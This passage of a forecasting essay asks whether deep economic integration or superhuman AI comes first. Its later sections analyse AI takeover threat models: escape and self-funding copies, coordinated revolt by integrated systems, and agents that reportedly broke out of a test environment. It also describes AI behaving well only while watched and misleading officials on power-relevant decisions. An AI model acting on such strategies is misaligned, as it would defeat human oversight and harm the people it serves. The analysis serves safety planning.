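*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how physical production could speed up after AI has automated cognitive work. AI would first direct human workers. For example, an AI system might watch through a worker's camera and explain through an earpiece how to install a machine. People with little training, including office workers who had lost their jobs, could then do skilled work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

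Robots would gradually replace people in physical work and then build more robots, along with the factories, chips and power stations they need. Davidson and Hadshar think this system could double in size about once a year with current physical technology. They also describe a much more speculative stage in which microscopic machines copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

Binder reaches a similar figure by a different method. The American government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder used the 2017 tables to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and everything they made went into further growth. If $100 worth of robots, machines and buildings can produce another $100 worth in a year, after replacing what wears out, the economy doubles every year. Today's economy cannot grow this way because there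 would be no workers for the new factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, robot factories | About 1 year | AI does all cognitive work and robots replace human hands |
| Binder, main estimate | About 1 year | The economy reinvests everything it makes |
| Binder, with construction delays | Well under 2 years | As above, but factories take time to build |
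| Binder, half reinvested | 20 months | People consume the other half |
| Binder, without fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 | Solar, batteries and nuclear at today's costs |
| Epoch AI, as 80,000 Hours reports it | 2.6 years (30% growth a year) | General-purpose robots cost under $10,000 |

Binder finds that the estimates would hardly change if robots and chips were ten times as expensive, because robots and chips are a small part of everything the economy would have to build. The result also doesn't require new inventions or superintelligence.

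It does require robots that can do practically every job in mining, construction and manufacturing, which nobody can build yet. Binder replies that a few missing tasks would matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This answers the problem of weak links well if the remaining tasks are easy to learn, but less well if they require electricians with ten years' experience.

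The yearly doubling also describes an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's factories, Binder expects total production to take several years to double, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year. An industrial explosion would therefore look fairly slow at first, and investors competing for machinery and building work might push up the prices of both.

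### Power, land and local consent

Electricity would be one of the slower parts to expand. In Binder's model, generation doubles in about four years, then again in two. The first doubling means growth of 19% a year, compared with 2% or 3% in the United States recently. China took about six years to double its generation after 2000, during one of the fastest expansions in history.

Running the robots would take relatively little of this power. At 500 watts each, 720 million robots would use about a tenth of the world's present electricity. Factories, mines and data centres would need far more, and connecting new supplies is slow. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from applying for a grid connection to starting up. AI might shorten the engineering studies, but concrete foundations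 would still take time to set and landowners could still refuse to sell.

Local opposition is already slowing data centre construction. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

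In an interview with Forethought, Binder defended an estimate of roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation, and he argues that if one state refuses the robots, another will take them and the profits. Harwood is a small example of a place that agreed. Companies can move a data centre to another county, so scattered local bans will probably delay construction and make it more expensive rather than stop it. But the votes show that people may object before AI has taken over much of their work, and a national ban would be much harder to avoid.

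A shortage of data centres would slow both deep integration and the development of superintelligence. Which it delayed more would depend on how AI companies divided their chips between the two.

### Where physical work comes in the sequence

AI could plausibly be deeply integrated into cognitive work first, then become strongly superhuman, and then automate physical work. In the earlier example with fast adoption and a three-year capability interval, strongly superhuman AI arrives about seven months after deep integration. If factories are making a million capable robots a year when AI reaches human level, and they triple production every year, they will take between six and seven years to build 720 million.

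Strongly superhuman AI would come before both kinds of automation if the capability interval were one year, but could come after both if it were ten. 80,000 Hours describes a similar division of opinion. People who expect a fast takeoff foresee an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, followed by an industrial explosion, while those who expect a slow takeoff foresee AI, technology and industry accelerating together over 5 to 20 years.

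Automating cognitive work may also speed up physical automation and so narrow the gap between the two. Korinek expects physical labour to become more valuable once AI does the cognitive work, which would give companies a huge incentive to improve robots. Strongly superhuman AI could help by designing better robot hands or more realistic simulations. Factories would still need time to build the robots, unless the AI found a way to make far more use of existing machines.

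Deep integration as defined here concerns cognitive and operational work, so slow progress in robotics does not rule it out. If the definition included physical work, AI could not do 80% of all work without vast numbers of robots, because about three-quarters of the world's workers do mainly physical jobs. Strongly superhuman AI would then arrive before deep integration in nearly every case, except where the capability interval is very long.

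AI can be deeply integrated while still depending on human labour, because the test is whether organisations could quickly manage without AI. Organisations that rely on manual work will differ in this respect. A plumbing firm might let AI handle its quotes, bookings and invoices and still be able to return to a telephone and a notebook within a week. An electricity company might employ thousands of repair crews but have nobody left who could balance the grid or decide where to send the crews. Only the electricity company would have deeply integrated AI, but that AI would still depend on the crews, which would give people some power over it.

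Davidson and Hadshar's first stage could bring the same dependence to building sites and factories before robots arrive. If workers spent ten years following an AI's instructions through an earpiece, they could still lay pipes, but few might know how to plan the job.

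## Forecasts from experts and forecasters

Surveys of experts give many dates for human-level AI but little evidence on whether AI will be deeply integrated into the economy first. The two most useful recent surveys suggest opposite answers. In one, experts expect AI to matter as much as electricity before it can outperform most professionals. In the other, economists expect people to keep doing much of the work for decades, even if AI outperforms them at most tasks by 2030.

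### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is now mainly of historical interest. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of the people they contacted took part.

The researchers forecast when AI would reach two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" meant that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

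An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than humans should also be able to do every occupation better, or be very close to it. The forecast dates for the two should therefore nearly match, but they have been far apart since the 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reported.

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
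|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap shrank by 35 years between the last two surveys, which were 14 months apart, so researchers probably did not have a firm view of it.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of such a job will probably give a later date. Smaller changes to the questions also had large effects. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put the task milestone 17 years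 away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

Both survey questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the 69-year gap an expected adoption lag. Some of the researchers surveyed may have ignored the instruction and pictured hospitals that still employed surgeons, so part of the gap could be an expected lag, but the survey doesn't show how much.

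Researchers also estimated how long AI would take to become vastly better than humans at all professions once machines could do every task better. These estimates are more useful for working out whether deep integration or strongly superhuman AI comes first. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within 30. Interpolating between these gives a very long capability interval, with even odds of it ending within about 17 to 24 years, depending on the shape of the curve. Even the slowest adoption curve used earlier reaches deep integration in about seven years, so on these answers integration would come first.

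The same researchers were less sure that progress would be slow when asked about an intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that it is broadly correct to argue that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The researchers also answered before AI wrote most of the code at leading AI companies, so the long interval they forecast is weak evidence about 2026.

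### Newer panels and prediction platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 round, which included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The question defined AGI as an AI system that is on sale, costs at most five times as much as human labour, and outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks.

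The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' date for even odds to about 2057.

The panel also forecast AI's importance to society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24% that it would rank with agriculture and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. Together, these give a 70% chance of an effect at least as large as electricity's by 2040, but the experts' other answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. They apparently expect weaker AI to transform society before AGI arrives, as Paul Christiano does. A technology can have that much effect without doing most of the work in the economy, for instance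 through medical discoveries, so their answers support early transformation more clearly than early deep integration.

Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus expect AGI much sooner than the expert panel does. Sarma and colleagues report that the users' median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do, which explains some of the difference. The 2033 date also concerns capability alone, so it is compatible with deep economic integration coming either before or after strongly superhuman AI.

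### Economists and AI experts on the same questions

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, came closer to testing whether people expect deep integration before strongly superhuman AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they invited finished it.

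Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, matches their cost and reliability, and can do years of research in months or even days. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Karger and colleagues stressed that the scenarios described what AI could do and that adoption might lag behind.

Respondents then made an overall forecast for the American economy, without assuming a particular scenario, and a separate forecast for each of the three scenarios. The table gives the economists' median forecasts overall and for the rapid scenario.

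| Measure | Recent level | 2050, everything considered | 2050, after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in output | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| White-collar share of the labour force | 20.4% | 22% | 20% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% | 40% | 62% |

In the last column's scenario, AI has been better than people at most tasks for twenty years, but white-collar workers still make up a fifth of the labour force and more than a third of working hours involve no generative AI.

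In the rapid scenario, economists expected AI to assist with 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. That gives a speed k of about 0.08 a year, roughly half the speed at which electric motors spread through American factories. At that rate, AI would assist with 80% of hours in about 2061, 31 years after it overtook people at most tasks. AI researchers' answers in 2023 implied that it would take 17 to 24 years to go from AI that beats people at every task to strongly superhuman AI. Even if it took that long, strongly superhuman AI would arrive before AI assisted with 80% of hours, provided that AI went from most tasks to every task within about seven years.

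Assisted hours can understate integration. If AI does a job alone, there are no human hours to assist, and a white-collar worker who supervises a hundred AI agents still counts as one worker. The economists could therefore have expected more integration than the table suggests, but their written reasons make this less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, reports that economists pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, and to the time needed to build power plants and data centres.

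AI experts expected faster growth than economists did if AI progressed rapidly, 5.3% a year by 2050, but they forecast almost the same share of AI-assisted hours, 60%. Superforecasters expected 33%. Economists are therefore not alone in expecting slow adoption, though the few people willing to spend eight hours on a survey may not be typical of their groups.

### Capability, diffusion and takeoff

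Sarma and colleagues trace disagreements about AI's future to three questions:

- Capability: can larger versions of today's systems reach human-level ability, or does AI need a new approach?
- Diffusion: how quickly would human-level AI change the economy?
- Takeoff: how quickly would AI improve after reaching human level?

People who disagree about diffusion mostly disagree about the adoption lag, and people who disagree about takeoff disagree about the capability interval. Capability has less effect on the order because it mainly moves both events earlier or later together. Two people can agree on which comes first even if one expects human-level AI in 2029 and the other in 2055, and they can disagree even if both expect it in 2035. But the best-known forecasts are dates for human-level AI, which mostly reflect views about capability.

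Economists seem to disagree more about how AI will spread through the economy than about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues found that economists' long-term forecasts differed mainly because they had different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress.

Better data on how businesses use AI today may not lead optimists and pessimists to agree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. The optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts. On jobs and the risk of human extinction, they disagreed mainly about what would happen and why.

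People can also give similar forecasts for opposite reasons. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, in which some forecasters attributed the rush to build data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring companies far more revenue without more staff. Averaging their forecasts would hide this disagreement about whether AI will do much of the work.

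### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. About a year after the paper, in November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven famous problems that carry this million-dollar prize. A 60% chance by 2040 does not rule out success in 2026, but hardly any of the experts who gave 30% can have expected it so soon.

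Forecasts of AI's progress in software have also been too slow. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the time horizon doubled every 131 days, the rate Tadepalli used, it would reach eight hours around November 2026.

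Researchers have moved their dates later for some other kinds of work. The 2016 and 2023 surveys had 18 tasks in common, and researchers gave later dates for 15 of them in 2023. They also gave later dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for AI researchers. These changes suggest that the 2016 forecasts were too early for work that involves physical objects or customers, though they reflect opinions rather than outcomes.

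American businesses' forecasts of their own AI use were too high at first and have lately been too low. Most long-range forecasts of adoption, including those by Karger and colleagues, are for 2030 or later, so nobody can check them yet.

Forecasters have underestimated AI most clearly in mathematics and software, the skills that matter most for automating AI research. Nobody has found an equally clear tendency to underestimate adoption. If this continues, strongly superhuman AI is more likely than the surveys imply to arrive before AI is deeply integrated into the economy.

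However, accuracy about test scores is a poor guide to whom to trust about whether deep integration or strongly superhuman AI will come first. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Some people who expect it later think scores will rise just as quickly, but doubt that high scores mean AI is close to doing people's jobs.

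### Asking about the order directly

None of these surveys asked people which event would come first, and separate dates cannot supply the answer. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | Strongly superhuman AI | Deep integration |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2030 | 2032 |
| Medium | 2045 | 2050 |
| Slow | 2060 | 2040 |

Strongly superhuman AI comes before deep integration in two of the three futures, even though the forecaster's median date is 2045 for strongly superhuman AI and 2040 for deep integration.

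The question also has to ask for the respondent's own probability. In 2025 the institute's panel estimated what percentage of its members would choose each scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of that scenario. Somebody certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 77% "moderate" would have answered 23%, even though they were sure most of the panel would reject the rapid scenario. The institute later corrected the wording of its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

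A direct question could read:

> Deep integration means that AI performs at least 80% of cognitive and operational work in the United States, and most large organisations would need more than a year to restore that work without AI. Strongly superhuman AI means AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, even if only its developer can use it. What is your probability that, by 2100, (a) deep integration comes first by more than a year, (b) strongly superhuman AI comes first by more than a year, (c) they come within a year of each other, or (d) neither happens? If only one happens, it counts as first.

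The four probabilities should add up to 100%. Respondents should then estimate what share of cognitive work AI will be doing when strongly superhuman AI first exists, because "capability first" would cover both 10% and 75%, which are very different situations. Half the respondents should see the two events in the opposite order, so researchers can measure how much the wording affects the answers.

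## How the order affects the ways AI could come to dominate

AI could come to dominate people by two main routes. On the capability route, a strongly superhuman AI starts with only a small role in the economy and gains power by inventing things, persuading people or breaking into computers. On the integration route, AI of roughly human ability uses the leverage it already has from being deeply integrated into the economy.

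### The capability route

Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of the capability route in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Holden Karnofsky summarises it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). An AI first researches how to build better AI, which produces a system that can hack into software across the world, manipulate people, make a fortune and design weapons that are cheap to build but strong enough to defeat armies. It also plans well enough to avoid attempting anything that people might detect and stop. An AI with all these abilities would have a decisive strategic advantage.

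AI could become capable enough to dominate somewhat before it is strongly superhuman, because it might not need to surpass humans at every task. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers AI that outperforms the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. An AI that was brilliant at hacking and persuasion but poor at running a restaurant would not be strongly superhuman as defined here, but it could be just as dangerous as one that was.

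At the start, the AI needs only chips and a way to affect the outside world, such as an internet connection or people who act on its advice. It has to obtain everything else, and the hardest step is turning intelligence into physical power. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (2026), he suggested that even if it couldn't get people to do what it wanted, it could build an army of robots or take over networked infrastructure.

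Recruiting people is the most plausible of these methods, because criminals and ordinary firms already hire people they never meet. Building a robot army would take years, since robots lag behind other AI. Taking over infrastructure works only where people have already connected it. New weapons might need less equipment, but someone would have to make and test them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

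Doing terrible harm is also easier than staying in power afterwards. An AI that killed most people before robots could run power stations and chip factories would soon lose its electricity. Until robots could do that work, an AI would have good reason to keep people alive and working for it, or to wait. Superior intelligence can make up for a lack of physical means, but mostly by getting people to provide them.

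### The integration route

Karnofsky argues that AI could also defeat people without being cleverer than they are, by outnumbering them. His example assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ a second. The chips that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year.

The figures used earlier for the supply of AI workers give a much smaller population. If training took 10²⁷ calculations and each copy needed 3 × 10¹⁴ a second, the same chips could run only about 100,000 copies for a year. All the world's AI chips could do the work of about 130 million people, while the working-age population is around 5 billion. If the AI workforce grew fivefold a year, it would catch up in a little over two years. AI probably could not take control through numbers alone as soon as it reached human level, but it could within a few years.

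Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes AI gaining power more through its position than its numbers. Developers keep whichever AI does best in training. An AI that wanted influence would do well, because doing its job well is a good way to get more influence. Once in use, it would keep being helpful while firms and governments gave it more to do. Eventually people would depend on AI so much that they could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, as AI systems stopped obeying because they no longer gained anything by it.

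To dominate after it has been integrated into the economy, AI needs professional competence and the ability to recognise an opportunity. It doesn't have to break in, because people have already given it access. They may also have lost the knowledge needed to take the work back. At first, a firm has to understand a job well before it can give it to AI, but Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, expects AI to take over the work of understanding jobs as well.

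Force would still matter if AI came to dominate through economic integration. Carl Shulman commented on Christiano's essay that its wording leads readers to imagine a takeover without robot armies. He argued that AI would control or create military power that people could not overcome. AI that only ran payrolls and processed insurance claims could cause chaos, but soldiers could still retake the data centres. The integration route therefore requires AI in the armed forces or in services they cannot do without.

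### Whether AI systems would act together

A revolt by AI systems of roughly human ability would fail if most of them stayed loyal. Suppose five AI models each do a fifth of a country's essential work, and a takeover needs four of them. If each has an independent 10% chance of being willing to join, the chance that at least four are willing is about one in 2,200. If their developers trained them in the same way, so that a flaw that makes one willing makes all five willing, the chance is one in ten.

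Copies of a single model share any flaw it has. Different companies' models are less alike, but the companies train them with similar methods and on much of the same text. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between many AI systems won't help if the systems all have goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate with one another. That is true, but their willingness to cooperate is the assumption most in doubt. Two AI systems could each want something different from what people want and still have no reason to trust each other.

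AI agents can organise themselves in ways nobody planned. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that found ways to communicate through shared computer systems during cybersecurity tests. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and agents eventually got out of their test environment and into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But OpenAI had set these agents similar tasks, so the incident is better evidence that agents can coordinate than that they would agree on a plan against people.

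### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose power even if no AI system acted to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. Wages make up about 60% of American output and consumer spending about 70%, so firms need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments rely on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

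If AI did people's work more cheaply, firms and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted. This could happen even if AI systems had no shared aims, because competition would push organisations to hand more work and decisions to AI. A company that let AI approve purchases instantly would beat one that waited for a manager, and a state that automated its army might lead worried neighbours to do the same. In the milder version, people become richer in absolute terms but have less and less say. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they cannot afford to live.

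Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway, however, became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. But it still taxes its citizens and needs them to work, so it doesn't show that democracy would survive if the state needed neither taxes nor labor from its citizens.

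Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People afraid of AI will organise, strike and vote against it, so its spread might stop, reverse or lead to serious conflict. The American votes against data centres support this. Kulveit and colleagues answer that organisations and countries that hold back on AI will lose to those that don't. Their answer is convincing for a small firm but less so for a country as large as the United States, which could limit AI in its courts or police without collapsing.

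Resistance also affects the order of the two events. If the public stopped hospitals and government offices from using AI but left AI companies' research alone, integration would slow down and strongly superhuman AI would be more likely to come first.

| Way of losing control | What AI must be able to do | What access it must already have | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover from a narrow base | Far outperform people at research, hacking, strategy or persuasion | Chips and a way to affect the outside world | People notice early, before it gains physical means |
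| Revolt by integrated AI | Do professional work and recognise when other systems will join in | Essential jobs, including some in or close to the armed forces | The systems have different aims, or people can still do the work |
| Gradual disempowerment | Do most work more cheaply than people | Most jobs in business and government | Voters and governments keep people in important positions |

As Daniel Kokotajlo's point about lost influence implies, any of these could happen before economic growth speeds up.

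### Whether late integration protects people

If AI becomes strongly superhuman while people still do most of the work, people can switch off data centres without closing hospitals, and the AI has fewer automated systems to take over. But these advantages help only if somebody notices the danger in time. If a company has restricted access to the model, perhaps only its own staff could notice.

Late integration also leaves people less prepared. Courts would have few rules for AI agents, and most officials would never have managed one. Karnofsky thinks a world with few AI systems could be even more dangerous than one full of them. He borrows Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe a world where a single escaped AI could rent computers, earn money and use it to run more copies, with little competition.

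Wide use of AI would make it harder for an escaped AI to fund more copies of itself through paid work, though it could still steal. It would have to compete with legitimate AI workers, who would push down the price of that work. Suppose renting enough computing power to run one copy costs $3 an hour. If firms still pay people $30 an hour for the same work, an escaped AI posing as a human freelancer makes $27 an hour, enough to run nine more copies. If millions of legitimate AI workers have already pushed the rate down to $3.50 an hour, it makes only 50 cents an hour and must work six hours to run another copy for one hour.

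The protection might not last long either. A superhuman AI that wanted power could offer cures, profits and military advice, and people would integrate it themselves. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems wait until they run nearly everything before they attack. Late integration would then give people extra time, but this would help only if they used it to find out what the AI is trying to do.

### Integration in a few critical places

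National averages could miss the kinds of integration that matter most. The American armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, less than 1% of the country's workforce. Automating all of their work would hardly change AI's share of the economy, but it would remove the soldiers who might refuse an order. Christiano's essay describes military leaders who give an order, find that the automated system ignores it, and then realize they depend on the same system to respond.

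Even people who dislike automation could feel strong pressure to adopt it. Amodei has said that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deploy them first (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

An AI that already ran essential infrastructure such as the power grid would have leverage over nearly every other organisation, including those that never used AI, because it could cut off their electricity. People could counter that threat by keeping engineers who could run the grid by hand.

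AI companies are the most important case because the two routes to dominance, integration and superhuman ability, can combine there. If AI did most of the research and also monitored other AI, it could shape its successors' aims while the rest of the economy stayed much the same. It would first gain leverage from being integrated into the company's work, and superhuman ability soon afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Apollo Research, which tests AI for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to require reports on how much of this work the companies have automated.

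A whole country could also take this path. In a comment on Christiano's essay, the researcher Wei Dai suggested that AI-run companies might merge more easily than human ones, because copies of one system don't have conflicting interests. A country that let a single AI manage its entire economy might outcompete the others, until that AI gained a decisive strategic advantage and turned on everyone. Deep integration would then produce the kind of lead that people usually associate with a sudden jump in ability.

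### Handing over authority willingly

People might give superhuman AI authority, so it might not have to take power. This became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI once doing so is safe. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

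Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task such as designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by the article.

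The leaders state similar positions, and the harder question is whether anyone has a plan for keeping people in charge. OpenAI's Dean Ball calls the expectation that AI will take over from people a "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said in a lecture, later adapted as an essay for OpenAI, that people in the industry share this expectation because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI company who did not want rule by AI but feared human extinction more. Mowshowitz argues that every alternative to a handover is either worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence.

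Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, that Amodei supports a handover. Even if Amodei were sincere and everyone meant to keep to his distinction, it could still fail, because governing consists largely of tasks, such as drafting budgets, assessing threats and advising ministers. If AI did all of them, ministers might keep the right to decide but have no independent basis for their decisions.

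A right to overrule AI also gets harder to use as AI improves. Suppose officials are right about 80% of yes-or-no decisions and AI about 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, AI is right 83% of the time. If AI improves to 99%, it is right in 96% of disagreements, so officials would have good reason to stop overruling it. Yet an AI with aims of its own could give excellent advice for years and mislead officials only on the few decisions that affected its power, and they would not be able to tell from its record.

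An AI that is already superhuman could therefore become deeply integrated into the economy because people willingly hand control to it. This could happen quickly, since few people would be trying to stop it. Its safety depends on knowing what the AI wants, which good results alone cannot establish.

### What each order calls for

Forethought's two paths require different preparations. In the "silent intelligence explosion", superintelligence comes first. For this path, Forethought recommends preparing to automate safety research, so that AI can help check its successors, and perhaps preparing a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the most dangerous period. People could leave many later problems to superintelligent AI if it was safe and shared their aims.

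In the "turbocharged economy" scenario, AI changes society rapidly before superintelligence arrives. Forethought suggests developing laws and technical rules for agents of roughly human ability, and preventing small groups from gaining too much power. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a newsletter version of the same article, adds that plans that need strong political support become more realistic because voters will care much more about AI. It also recommends contingency plans in case governments cannot keep up with private companies.

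Preparing only for the silent path would be a mistake, because some decisions cannot wait for superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite agreements to share power, which are easier to reach before anyone knows who will have the most. They also imagine the technological progress of the last century squeezed into ten years. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Governments that had already learned to use AI for analysis and negotiation would cope better, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want to remove bureaucratic obstacles to government use of AI now.

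### Whether to speed up adoption

Forethought proposes making the silent path less likely by speeding up uses of AI that do little to advance superintelligence, such as forecasting and coordination tools. Wider use would let people make mistakes with weaker systems, build better defences and write rules based on experience.

Faster adoption also creates the dependence that makes the integration route possible. Once AI runs essential services, reducing that dependence could be very expensive. Years without a disaster might make people too confident in AI, since an AI may behave well only while its operators could catch it misbehaving.

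Adoption policy can change the order only if the capability interval is neither very short nor very long. If AI does 10% of cognitive work when it reaches human level, reaching 80% within a year requires an adoption speed k of about 3.6, which is more than twice the fast curve used earlier and which no government is likely to achieve. If the interval is ten years, integration comes first even on the slow curve. The table shows what policy might do for intervals between one and ten years, starting from a k of 1.0.

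| Policy | Years to deep integration | Years to strongly superhuman AI | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.6 | 3.0 | Capability |
| Adoption 20% faster | 3.0 | 3.0 | Integration, by about five days |
| Adoption 20% faster, and the extra revenue speeds up research | 3.0 | 2.7 | Capability |
| Capability interval 20% longer | 3.58 | 3.60 | Integration, by about a week |

The third row is a serious objection to subsidising AI use in general, because customers' money pays for more chips and research. Slowing research avoids this problem and could work for a wider range of intervals, but it requires companies or governments to cooperate. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments should set the pace. Amodei has said AI may need limits on how far it can improve itself,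 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

The safety case for faster adoption is strongest for uses that improve people's judgement or defences and that people could later stop. For example, a government could use AI to find flaws in the software that runs its power grid while keeping engineers who can operate the grid without AI. The case is weakest for automating the army or the monitoring of AI research, where adoption would give AI the most leverage and mistakes would be hardest to reverse.
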